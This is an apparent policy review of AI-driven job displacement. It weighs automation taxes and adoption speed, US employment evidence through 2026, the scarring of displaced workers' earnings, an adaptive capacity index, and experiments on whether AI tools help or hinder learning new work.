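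The other two models support slowing automation more directly, though neither rules out cushioning workers' losses. Beraja and Zorzi favor a tax on automation because they think enough cash support would cost too much. Their argument for the tax would be much weaker if Congress were willing to spend $22 billion a year on that support. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax for as long as displaced workers lose income. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later if the retraining worked.

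Either tax would be hard to run. Officials would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, just as they would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also concede that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Beraja and Zorzi mention simpler measures, such as temporarily cutting subsidies for automation, as South Korea has done with its tax credits, or making firms pay severance when they automate jobs.

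### What delay would cost

Slowing AI adoption means going without some of its benefits for years. The slower of Levy Yeyati's two adoption curves delays the gain in productivity by about six years on average. If AI eventually raised output per worker by 7.2 percent, the output lost to the delay would total about 43 percent of one year's output, before discounting. If the gain were 30 percent, the loss would be nearly two years' output.

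Someone who expects AI to transform the economy has the most to lose from slowing it down. Across all the cases Levy Yeyati reports, the gain needed to justify moving from the slow path to the fast one never exceeds 20 percent, even when the test is total output, so a 30 percent gain would justify the fast path in all of them. But he doesn't consider AI that takes over more than 45 percent of work, and AI that raised output by 30 percent might take over more than that.

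Beraja and Zorzi's case for delay also depends on automation bringing only modest gains. In their simulation, it raises consumption by just 5.3 percent over the first 40 years, so most people lose little if it is slowed. With a more productive technology, other workers would probably lose more than the 0.19 percent Beraja and Zorzi find, and later generations more than the 0.08 percent.

A large gain in total output does not by itself help the people who lose their jobs. Levy Yeyati counts a dollar the same no matter who receives it, so the fast path can pass his test even though 26 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently.

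## How fast AI has displaced workers so far

The harm in Levy Yeyati's model comes from very large numbers of people losing their jobs within a few years. Nothing like that had happened in the United States by December 2026. But employers have been hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### Low unemployment in a shrinking workforce

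The U.S. economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected it to add about 90,000, according to *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026). The government also cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. Yet *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (Marketplace, 2026).

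Jobs and unemployment can fall together because the government measures them with different surveys. One asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. The other asks households who is working or looking for work, and it doesn't count people as unemployed once they stop looking. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the same year, to 6.9 million, so the number of people in work hardly changed and unemployment fell because the labour force shrank.

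Much of this may have nothing to do with AI. The population is ageing and fewer immigrants are arriving, so the economity needs fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment low. But the total doesn't show how many people retired as planned and how many gave up looking because nobody would hire them. If the missing million had all wanted work and couldn't find it, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent in November, roughly the same as a year earlier. Even on this most pessimistic assumption, the figures don't show large-scale displacement.

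Rainey quotes one economist who called the November figures "awesomely strong" and another, Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who sees a "low hire, low fire" economy. Few people lose their jobs in such an economy, but those who do, along with recent graduates, have trouble finding work. Graduates may also face competition from people with far more experience. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience submitted 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026.

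### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has already affected employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. To avoid counting new ADP customers as new jobs, they follow only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

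| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6 percent |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4 percent |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | About −11 percent |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | About +10 percent |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | About +10 percent |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from the top two rows that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy, but they do warn about employment among young workers. For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 who worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if employment had grown as fast as it did for people of the same age in other occupations. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

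The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off. Young people in the most exposed occupations now leave or lose their jobs less often than they did in 2022, and that rate has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Most of the harm therefore fell on people who were never hired, rather than on workers who were displaced. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

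Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. In occupations where users mostly work with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is the strongest reason to suspect that AI contributed to the decline, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect the two kinds of occupation differently.

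Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample over more than three and a half years, or about a third of a percent a year. The share is small because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. The national share is probably smaller still, because ADP's records overrepresent those occupations.

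### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap they found in young workers' employment, and some of the strongest reasons for doubt are in their own results. Young workers' employment diverged by about 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap falls to 9 points, and is only weakly significant, when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

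Adjusting for education may correct for something else that went wrong for graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The true figure could be between the two estimates or outside them.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline in AI-exposed jobs to AI. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that these jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed. According to a Brookings review of this research, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet similarly found that job postings for exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve had begun raising rates that March, and early AI models could do little of any worker's job.

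Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the early decline was mostly the end of a boom. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic. They had lost this gain by November 2022 but kept falling behind, and by mid-2026 they were about 17 points below where they had been before the pandemic. If the decline were only the end of a hiring boom, it should have stopped once they had lost their earlier gain. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the result. But this measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could easily miss how high rates affected software firms.

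Frank's finding is therefore a good reason not to blame AI for everything that happened in 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for a gap that kept widening until 2026. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) points out in *What is really happening to jobs?* that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted an earlier version of their study for other causes, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. By then AI was much more capable and many more firms were using it.

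The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI, because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Training beginners remotely is more expensive, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied much the same method to ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The two teams probably disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings rather than ADP's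 records.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large national survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew only 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the margin of error includes zero. The comparable figure from ADP is 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey found young people's employment growing much faster in the exposed occupations than in the others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses explain some of this difference. Young people who would once have joined a bank may also now be doing office work for hospitals and schools. If so, the ADP figures exaggerate the harm, and some young workers have adapted by changing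 industry.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Unemployment has not risen most in the occupations most exposed to AI, as it should have if AI were displacing many people who then couldn't find work. SIEPR divides workers into fifths by exposure and finds that, since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

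But this comparison would largely miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't in any of the five groups. The unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. AI may be part of the reason, according to SIEPR.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reach a similar view in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* by looking at where new workers come from. They link AI exposure to falling employment only among the young. The main reason is that fewer people are entering exposed occupations directly from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs and any difficulty unemployed people have in finding work matter less. Atkinson and Yamco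 infer that AI has only slightly affected the overall unemployment rate.

The findings from ADP and the household survey are therefore compatible. An insurance firm that used to hire twenty graduates a year can cut that to fifteen and keep all its existing staff. The five graduates it turns away may take other jobs, stay in education or be counted as unemployed without an occupation, none of which raises the unemployment rate for insurance clerks.

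### Studies from other countries

Research outside the United States is just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden. Another study it cites, covering 110 economies, found that job postings fell in exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release. It also cites work by the OECD and by Fairlie and Wu that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment. SIEPR mentions British research that found less hiring of young, exposed workers.

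Some of the most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers could link workers' use of AI to records of their employers. According to SIEPR, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. The study dates from 2025, so it can't show the effects of more capable models since then. It also covers people who already had jobs, whereas the American evidence of harm is mostly about people who were never hired.

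American employers seem to have become less pessimistic about hiring graduates. *The Capability Transfer* cites a survey in which employers planned in the autumn to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class, but by spring planned to hire 5.6 percent more. The survey measures plans rather than actual hiring, and the figure covers all kinds of jobs, but it doesn't suggest that entry-level work is about to disappear.

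### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item about the count, reports that employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total was 21 percent of all cuts announced in that period and 160 percent higher than the AI-attributed total for the same months of 2025.

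In November, employers blamed AI for more than sixteen times as many cuts as in October. A few large companies can cause a jump like this. Procter & Gamble announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Many of the workers covered by such an announcement still have their jobs, and some may leave by retiring. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for the industry.

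Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41 percent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025, but this is little reassurance about AI's effect on jobs, because more than half of the difference came from a 92 percent fall in government cuts. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than a year earlier.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of how many workers AI has displaced. Brookings points out that chief executives can blame AI for a layoff with some pride, while admitting that they hired too many people after the pandemic is embarrassing. Investors also keep asking companies how they will save money with AI, and companies can point to layoffs in response. SIEPR adds that some firms may be cutting staff to pay for AI investment, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but hasn't taken over the work. The count of AI layoffs can also be too low, since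 firms don't announce every layoff and may stop hiring instead of laying people off.

Even if all 142,393 cuts were real and AI had caused every one, they would affect only about one in a thousand American workers.

### Adoption has run ahead of displacement

AI has spread through workplaces much faster than it has removed jobs. SIEPR compares several surveys, all of which show AI use growing rapidly. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI, while more than 40 percent of employed people say they use it at work. These figures differ partly because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people. Most firms that have AI still use it narrowly, often in only one or two parts of the business.

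In the Census data, only 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80 percent of executives said their investments in AI had not yet changed how many people they employ or raised productivity. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms' employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after they adopted AI. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because firms that are already growing may be the most likely to buy new software.

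One result does link AI adoption to falling employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their workers use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. The states also differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

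Brookings found that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after 1984, when computers were spreading through offices, and after 1996, when the internet was doing the same. The pace has not picked up since ChatGPT's release. These figures can miss changes within an occupation, such as a software team keeping its senior programmers but no longer hiring juniors.

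Slow displacement today doesn't show that displacement will stay slow. In Levy Yeyati's S-shaped adoption curves, the fast and slow paths can look alike near the start. The table applies his formula, assuming that AI now removes 0.35 percent of jobs a year, which is about what the shortfall among young workers would imply if AI had caused all of it. This starting point is much earlier on both paths than his, and the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

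| Years from now | Share of workforce displaced each year, slow path | Share of workforce displaced each year, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 percent | 0.35 percent |
| 1 | 0.46 percent | 0.92 percent |
| 2 | 0.60 percent | 2.28 percent |
| 3 | 0.78 percent | 4.94 percent |

After one year, the paths differ by about 670,000 displaced workers a year in a workforce of 145 million, a gap that would be easy to miss amid ordinary job turnover. After three years, the gap is about 6 million a year. Someone watching only the national totals might not know which path the country was on until it was too late to prepare.

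### What the two sides can make of this

More than 40 percent of workers already use AI, unemployment is 4 percent, and it has risen no faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. People who think AI helps workers adapt can fairly cite these figures, because unemployment would follow this pattern if workers were adapting quickly. It would also follow this pattern if AI had displaced very few workers, and the low number of layoffs suggests that this is the main explanation. If few people have lost their jobs to AI, the figures are weak evidence of how quickly workers would find new jobs if many were displaced. Measuring that requires following people who have lost their jobs.

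Supporters of public help can argue against waiting for unemployment to rise, because the clearest change so far hardly shows up in unemployment figures. But the results from ADP are not evidence of mass displacement. Much of what supporters propose is also poorly suited to these results, since neither longer unemployment benefits nor wage insurance would help a graduate who has never had a job. The Wyden–Beyer bill's weekly payment would reach her, but Anthropic's would not start until unemployment rose to about 10 percent.

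## How displaced workers recover, and who recovers worst

An **earnings scar** is the gap, often lasting years, between what displaced workers earn and what similar workers who kept their jobs earn. Suppose a claims clerk earned $50,000 before her layoff and earns $46,000 five years later. A clerk at another insurer, who also earned $50,000 at the time of her layoff but kept his job, now earns $55,000. Her pay has fallen by $4,000, but her scar is $9,000, because she would probably have received the same raises.

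It is hard to find the right people to compare a displaced worker with. If a firm lays off its weakest staff, they might have fallen behind anyway. Economists therefore look for workers whose pay followed a similar path before the layoff. They also like to study plant closures and mass layoffs, in which strong workers lose their jobs along with weak ones.

In the classic study of displaced workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers after they left shrinking firms in the 1980s. Years later, the workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Manning and Aguirre note in their review of this research that the losses were larger in regions where employment was growing slowly.

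Workers' losses also depend on the national unemployment rate when they are laid off. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who had held their jobs for at least three years and lost them in mass layoffs. Over the next two decades, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, the difference is about $70,000.

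Recovery also depends on the kind of job people move into. One study in Manning and Aguirre's review found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to jobs demanding less skill never did. AI tools could therefore do a lot of good by helping people move into more skilled work, even if they didn't shorten the job search.

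### Workers displaced by earlier technologies

In April 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of whether losing a job to technology is worse than losing one for other reasons. According to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they used government surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost other jobs and with people who were never displaced.

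The workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their real pay fell by over 3 percent more when they found one. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than other displaced workers' earnings. For example, if someone who kept a $50,000 job earned $60,000 ten years later, a similar worker displaced by technology would earn about $55,000, and one displaced for another reason about $57,500. About half of the $5,000 gap comes with losing any job, and the rest is specific to technology.

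Mei and Rindels think technology-displaced workers recover poorly mainly because they move into more routine jobs that need fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. The technology that removed their old jobs also lowered the value of what they knew. People displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

The ten-point loss is smaller than the 25 percent loss in Pennsylvania, but the two studies covered different kinds of workers. The Pennsylvania workers had been with their employers for years, and Goldman found that workers who had spent less time in the job they lost did better.

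Recessions made the extra damage from technology worse. Compared with other displaced workers, people who lost a job to technology in a recession spent about three more weeks unemployed, on top of the extra month. Their risks of losing work again and of leaving the labour force each rose by a further five percentage points. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If employers do the same with AI, the small number of layoffs in 2026 is a poor guide to what would happen in the next recession, when displaced workers would also find it hardest to get new jobs. The automatic triggers for extra unemployment benefits would be more likely to work then, though, because the overall unemployment rate would be high.

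Retraining seemed to help. Lichtenberg reports that workers who took a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing their jobs had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The extra wage growth would close about a fifth of the gap with people who were never displaced. Some of the benefit may not come from the courses, since people who enrol may be more determined or have more savings.

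Most of the workers in the study lost their jobs before generative AI existed. Supporters of AI tools can fairly point out that a typist displaced in 1988 had no chatbot to help her learn another trade. The study also uses occupation to identify workers displaced by technology, so it probably includes some people in declining occupations who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons.

### Age, education and the length of a career

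Goldman found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and moved into jobs that used more analytical skill.

Other research also finds that older workers recover worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and older. Some of the older people presumably chose to retire. But the research that Manning and Aguirre review also finds that older job losers are less likely to retrain, move house or switch occupation, and that they lose more than twice as much of their earnings as younger ones. A 60-year-old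 has less reason than a 30-year-old to spend two years learning a trade, because she has fewer working years left to earn the money back.

Young workers lose earnings too. In another study from the same review, young displaced men at first earned 18.3 percent less than they otherwise would have, and were still 9.1 percent behind after five years. A small loss early in a career can add up to a large sum by retirement.

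The evidence on education is less consistent. One American study found that workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their pay after displacement, while high school dropouts lost 3 percent. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated, which fits Goldman's result. Graduates may find another job more easily, but they have more pay to lose, especially if their old employer paid for skills that other firms don't need.

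### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index tries to predict which workers would find it easiest to move to new jobs. It covers 356 occupations, which employ about 96 percent of American workers, and combines four measures for each one:

- **Savings.** The typical worker's wealth, leaving out the value of homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
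- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations. Occupations that the government expects to employ more people in 2034 count for more.
- **Local job density.** The number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation live, as a sign of how many other jobs are nearby.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

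Manning and Aguirre first convert each measure into the number of standard deviations by which the occupation is above or below average. Suppose an occupation is one standard deviation below average on savings, half a standard deviation below on skills and average on density, and its share of older workers is one standard deviation above average. Its four values are −1, −0.5, 0 and −1, because a larger share of older workers lowers the score, and their average is −0.625. Manning and Aguirre then rank the occupations by this average, weighting each by the number of people it employs. A score of 22 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 22 percent of American workers.

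| Occupation | AI exposure (percent) | Capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

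Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are in occupations that score above the median on capacity to adapt, but 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter. About nine-tenths of those 6.1 million are office clerks, general secretaries, medical secretaries or insurance sales agents. About 86 percent of these workers are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

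These workers' share of employment is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff. But the share varies little between places. It is 3.9 percent in the average metropolitan area and between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten areas. A programme for a few badly affected towns would therefore miss most of the people it was meant for, many of whom live in big cities.

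Nobody has yet tested the index on people displaced by AI. Manning and Aguirre weight its four measures equally for simplicity, not because they have evidence that each matters equally. The case for including savings is mixed. Savings help people pay their bills after a layoff, but most studies find that having more money during a job search does little to raise pay in the next job. In one of these studies, severance worth two months' earnings let people search longer but didn't meaningfully raise their later wages.

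The government survey doesn't support the prediction about clerical workers, though it is a rough check that covers every kind of displacement. Among long-tenured workers who lost sales and office jobs, 69.2 percent were back at work in January 2026, compared with 65.3 percent of those from management and professional jobs. The difference is too small to mean much, but office workers were clearly not doing much worse. They may have taken worse jobs, which these figures don't measure.

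The index could also fail if AI affects many occupations at once. Most of the evidence behind it comes from local layoffs, where displaced workers could look for work in related occupations that were still hiring. An analyst whose skills suit ten other occupations is well placed only if AI isn't shrinking those occupations too.

### Whether recovery has sped up since AI tools spread

American evidence so far suggests that people have been taking longer to get back to work since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If AI tools already helped displaced workers a lot, job searches should have become shorter, although AI tools are only one of many things that affect how long people search.

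In January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were back in a job, almost the same as the 65.7 percent of two years earlier. The share tends to rise and fall with the economy, as the titles of two earlier bureau releases show: *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013 were reemployed in January 2014* and *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed*. The latest figure is in the middle of that range, but it combines people who had had three years to find work with others who had had a few weeks.

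Among people who lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. Inflation may explain some of this drop, because wages rose unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, which made it easier to match an old wage in dollars.

Goldman used the same survey to study the first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The delay was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and older and three weeks for younger ones. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

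That is evidence against the claim that AI helps people adapt fast enough, because these workers could use AI tools and the earlier ones could not, but the evidence is weak. People in exposed occupations may have lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. The survey took place in January 2026, so few people laid off in 2025 had been out of their old jobs for a full year. Exposed workers may also have always taken longer to find jobs, since many look for specialised positions.

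In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) use monthly data to find that unemployed people's chances of getting a job have fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Before 2023, those chances rose and fell together in exposed and less exposed occupations.

The chance of finding a job fell most for people who usually have stable employment. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for workers who are almost always employed, but by only 2 points for those who are strongly attached to the workforce but unemployed more often. For example, if the monthly chance of finding a job drops from 40 to 27 percent, the average wait rises from 2.5 months to about 3.7. New entrants to the workforce saw only a modest decline, which is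 surprising because much of the concern about AI focuses on graduates.

Two other studies find that exposed workers are having more trouble getting hired. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find jobs, not because they lose them more often. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen no more in exposed occupations than in others, so the result may depend on how researchers measure exposure and group occupations. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combine exposure with each industry's demand for AI skills, measured from job advertisements, and find that job-finding fell most among workers for whom both are high. They estimate that AI has raised the normal level of unemployment, leaving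 aside booms and slumps, by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people, though with considerable uncertainty.

AI explains only part of the slower hiring. The rate at which people leave unemployment has fallen since mid-2023. Workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of that decline, and highly exposed workers for at most a third, according to *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025) finds that young graduates' job-finding rate has been falling since about 2000, long before ChatGPT.

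Longer job searches mean more people are unemployed for at least six months. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that their share of the unemployed has been rising since early 2023, which in the past happened only after recessions. Among unemployed mid-career workers with at least four years of college, the long-term share rose from 22 percent in 2018–19 to 29 percent. But it fell by 5 or 6 percentage points among older workers with less education, who may be finding jobs sooner or giving up sooner. Nearly four in ten people use up their unemployment benefits before they find work, according to Horsley's *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (2026).

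These results fit poorly with the adaptive capacity index, which rates mid-career graduates with steady work histories as well placed, because these workers are having more trouble than before. Financial analysts, for example, score 99 on the index, but Borovičková and Macaluso count them among the highly exposed workers whose chances of finding a job have fallen most. The index could still correctly identify who suffers most, because an analyst with savings can afford to turn down a bad offer and an office clerk may not be able to.

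People who think AI helps workers adapt can point to some encouraging evidence. Ahn and Carollo see recent signs that hiring of the most exposed workers is recovering. They also find that highly exposed workers have become more likely to change what they do within the same job. A paralegal who switches from drafting documents to checking the software's drafts has adapted without losing her job, so studies of displaced workers don't include her.

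Job searches might also have become even longer without AI tools. Comparing workers exposed to AI with other workers can't show whether this is true, because a laid-off warehouse worker can use the same chatbot as a laid-off analyst. A better test would compare displaced workers who use the tools with similar displaced workers who don't.

If AI displaced 1 percent of American workers a year, lengthening their job searches from six months to seven would raise the number of them out of work at any time from about 725,000 to about 846,000. AI tools would have to cut that extra month from the search before they could make up for any increase in layoffs.

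## Whether AI makes learning a new occupation cheaper or faster

AI could help a displaced worker enter a new occupation by teaching her the skills or by letting her do the work without them. In her first month, a payroll clerk who moves into data analysis could hand in work that looks the same whether she learned to write the code herself or described what she wanted to a chatbot and used what it produced.

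Relying on a chatbot is quicker than learning the occupation, since a worker could start almost at once. But if she can do the job after a short introduction to a chatbot, so can many other people, and her employer has little reason to pay her well or keep her. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automating part of a job can raise or lower the value of the rest, depending on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than the automated ones. If the chatbot does the hard part, the job should be easier to get but pay less, and a better chatbot may later do the easy part too.

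### Doing unfamiliar work with help

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to retraining. In spring 2024, the researchers asked consultants at the consulting firm BCG to do data-science tasks outside their usual skills, such as writing code to clean data. More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics. A randomly chosen half got ChatGPT and a short lesson in using it, while the others learned to use the websites that programmers normally consult. Each person did two tasks of up to 90 minutes, and 487 people finished.

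On the coding task, the consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it and came within 14 points of BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI. On the other two tasks they scored 20 and 18 points higher. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than those who hadn't.

Three hours under time pressure is a poor test of what people could learn from AI over several months. But a manager who saw only the finished coding task could easily have mistaken these consultants for data scientists. Wiles and colleagues also chose tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Newer models can probably solve some of them, and for those a firm would need neither the consultant nor the data scientist.

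Learners can make the same mistake about themselves. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had used AI systematically did worse alone afterwards than their performance with it suggested.

AI seems to help people with less education the most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to diagnose a business problem in a reply to their boss. They measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, where a rise of 0.1 from the average moves someone past about 4 in every 100 people. Without AI, the better-educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated, but with AI the gap was only 0.139.

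The less educated participants also kept some of the benefit. When Cruces and colleagues asked follow-up questions without the AI, those who had used it earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not. The questions covered the same problem and came immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show that anyone had learned a lasting skill. Still, firms might now give this kind of work to people without degrees. That would help displaced clerks, although they would face plenty of competition for it.

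### What people learn from an ordinary chatbot

People can learn less with a chatbot that gives answers than they would by studying without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

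According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly, but did no better or worse on the test than students who had practiced without AI.

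Working adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with programming tools that were new to them. The developers with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Some spent more than 30 percent of their time writing questions to the assistant.

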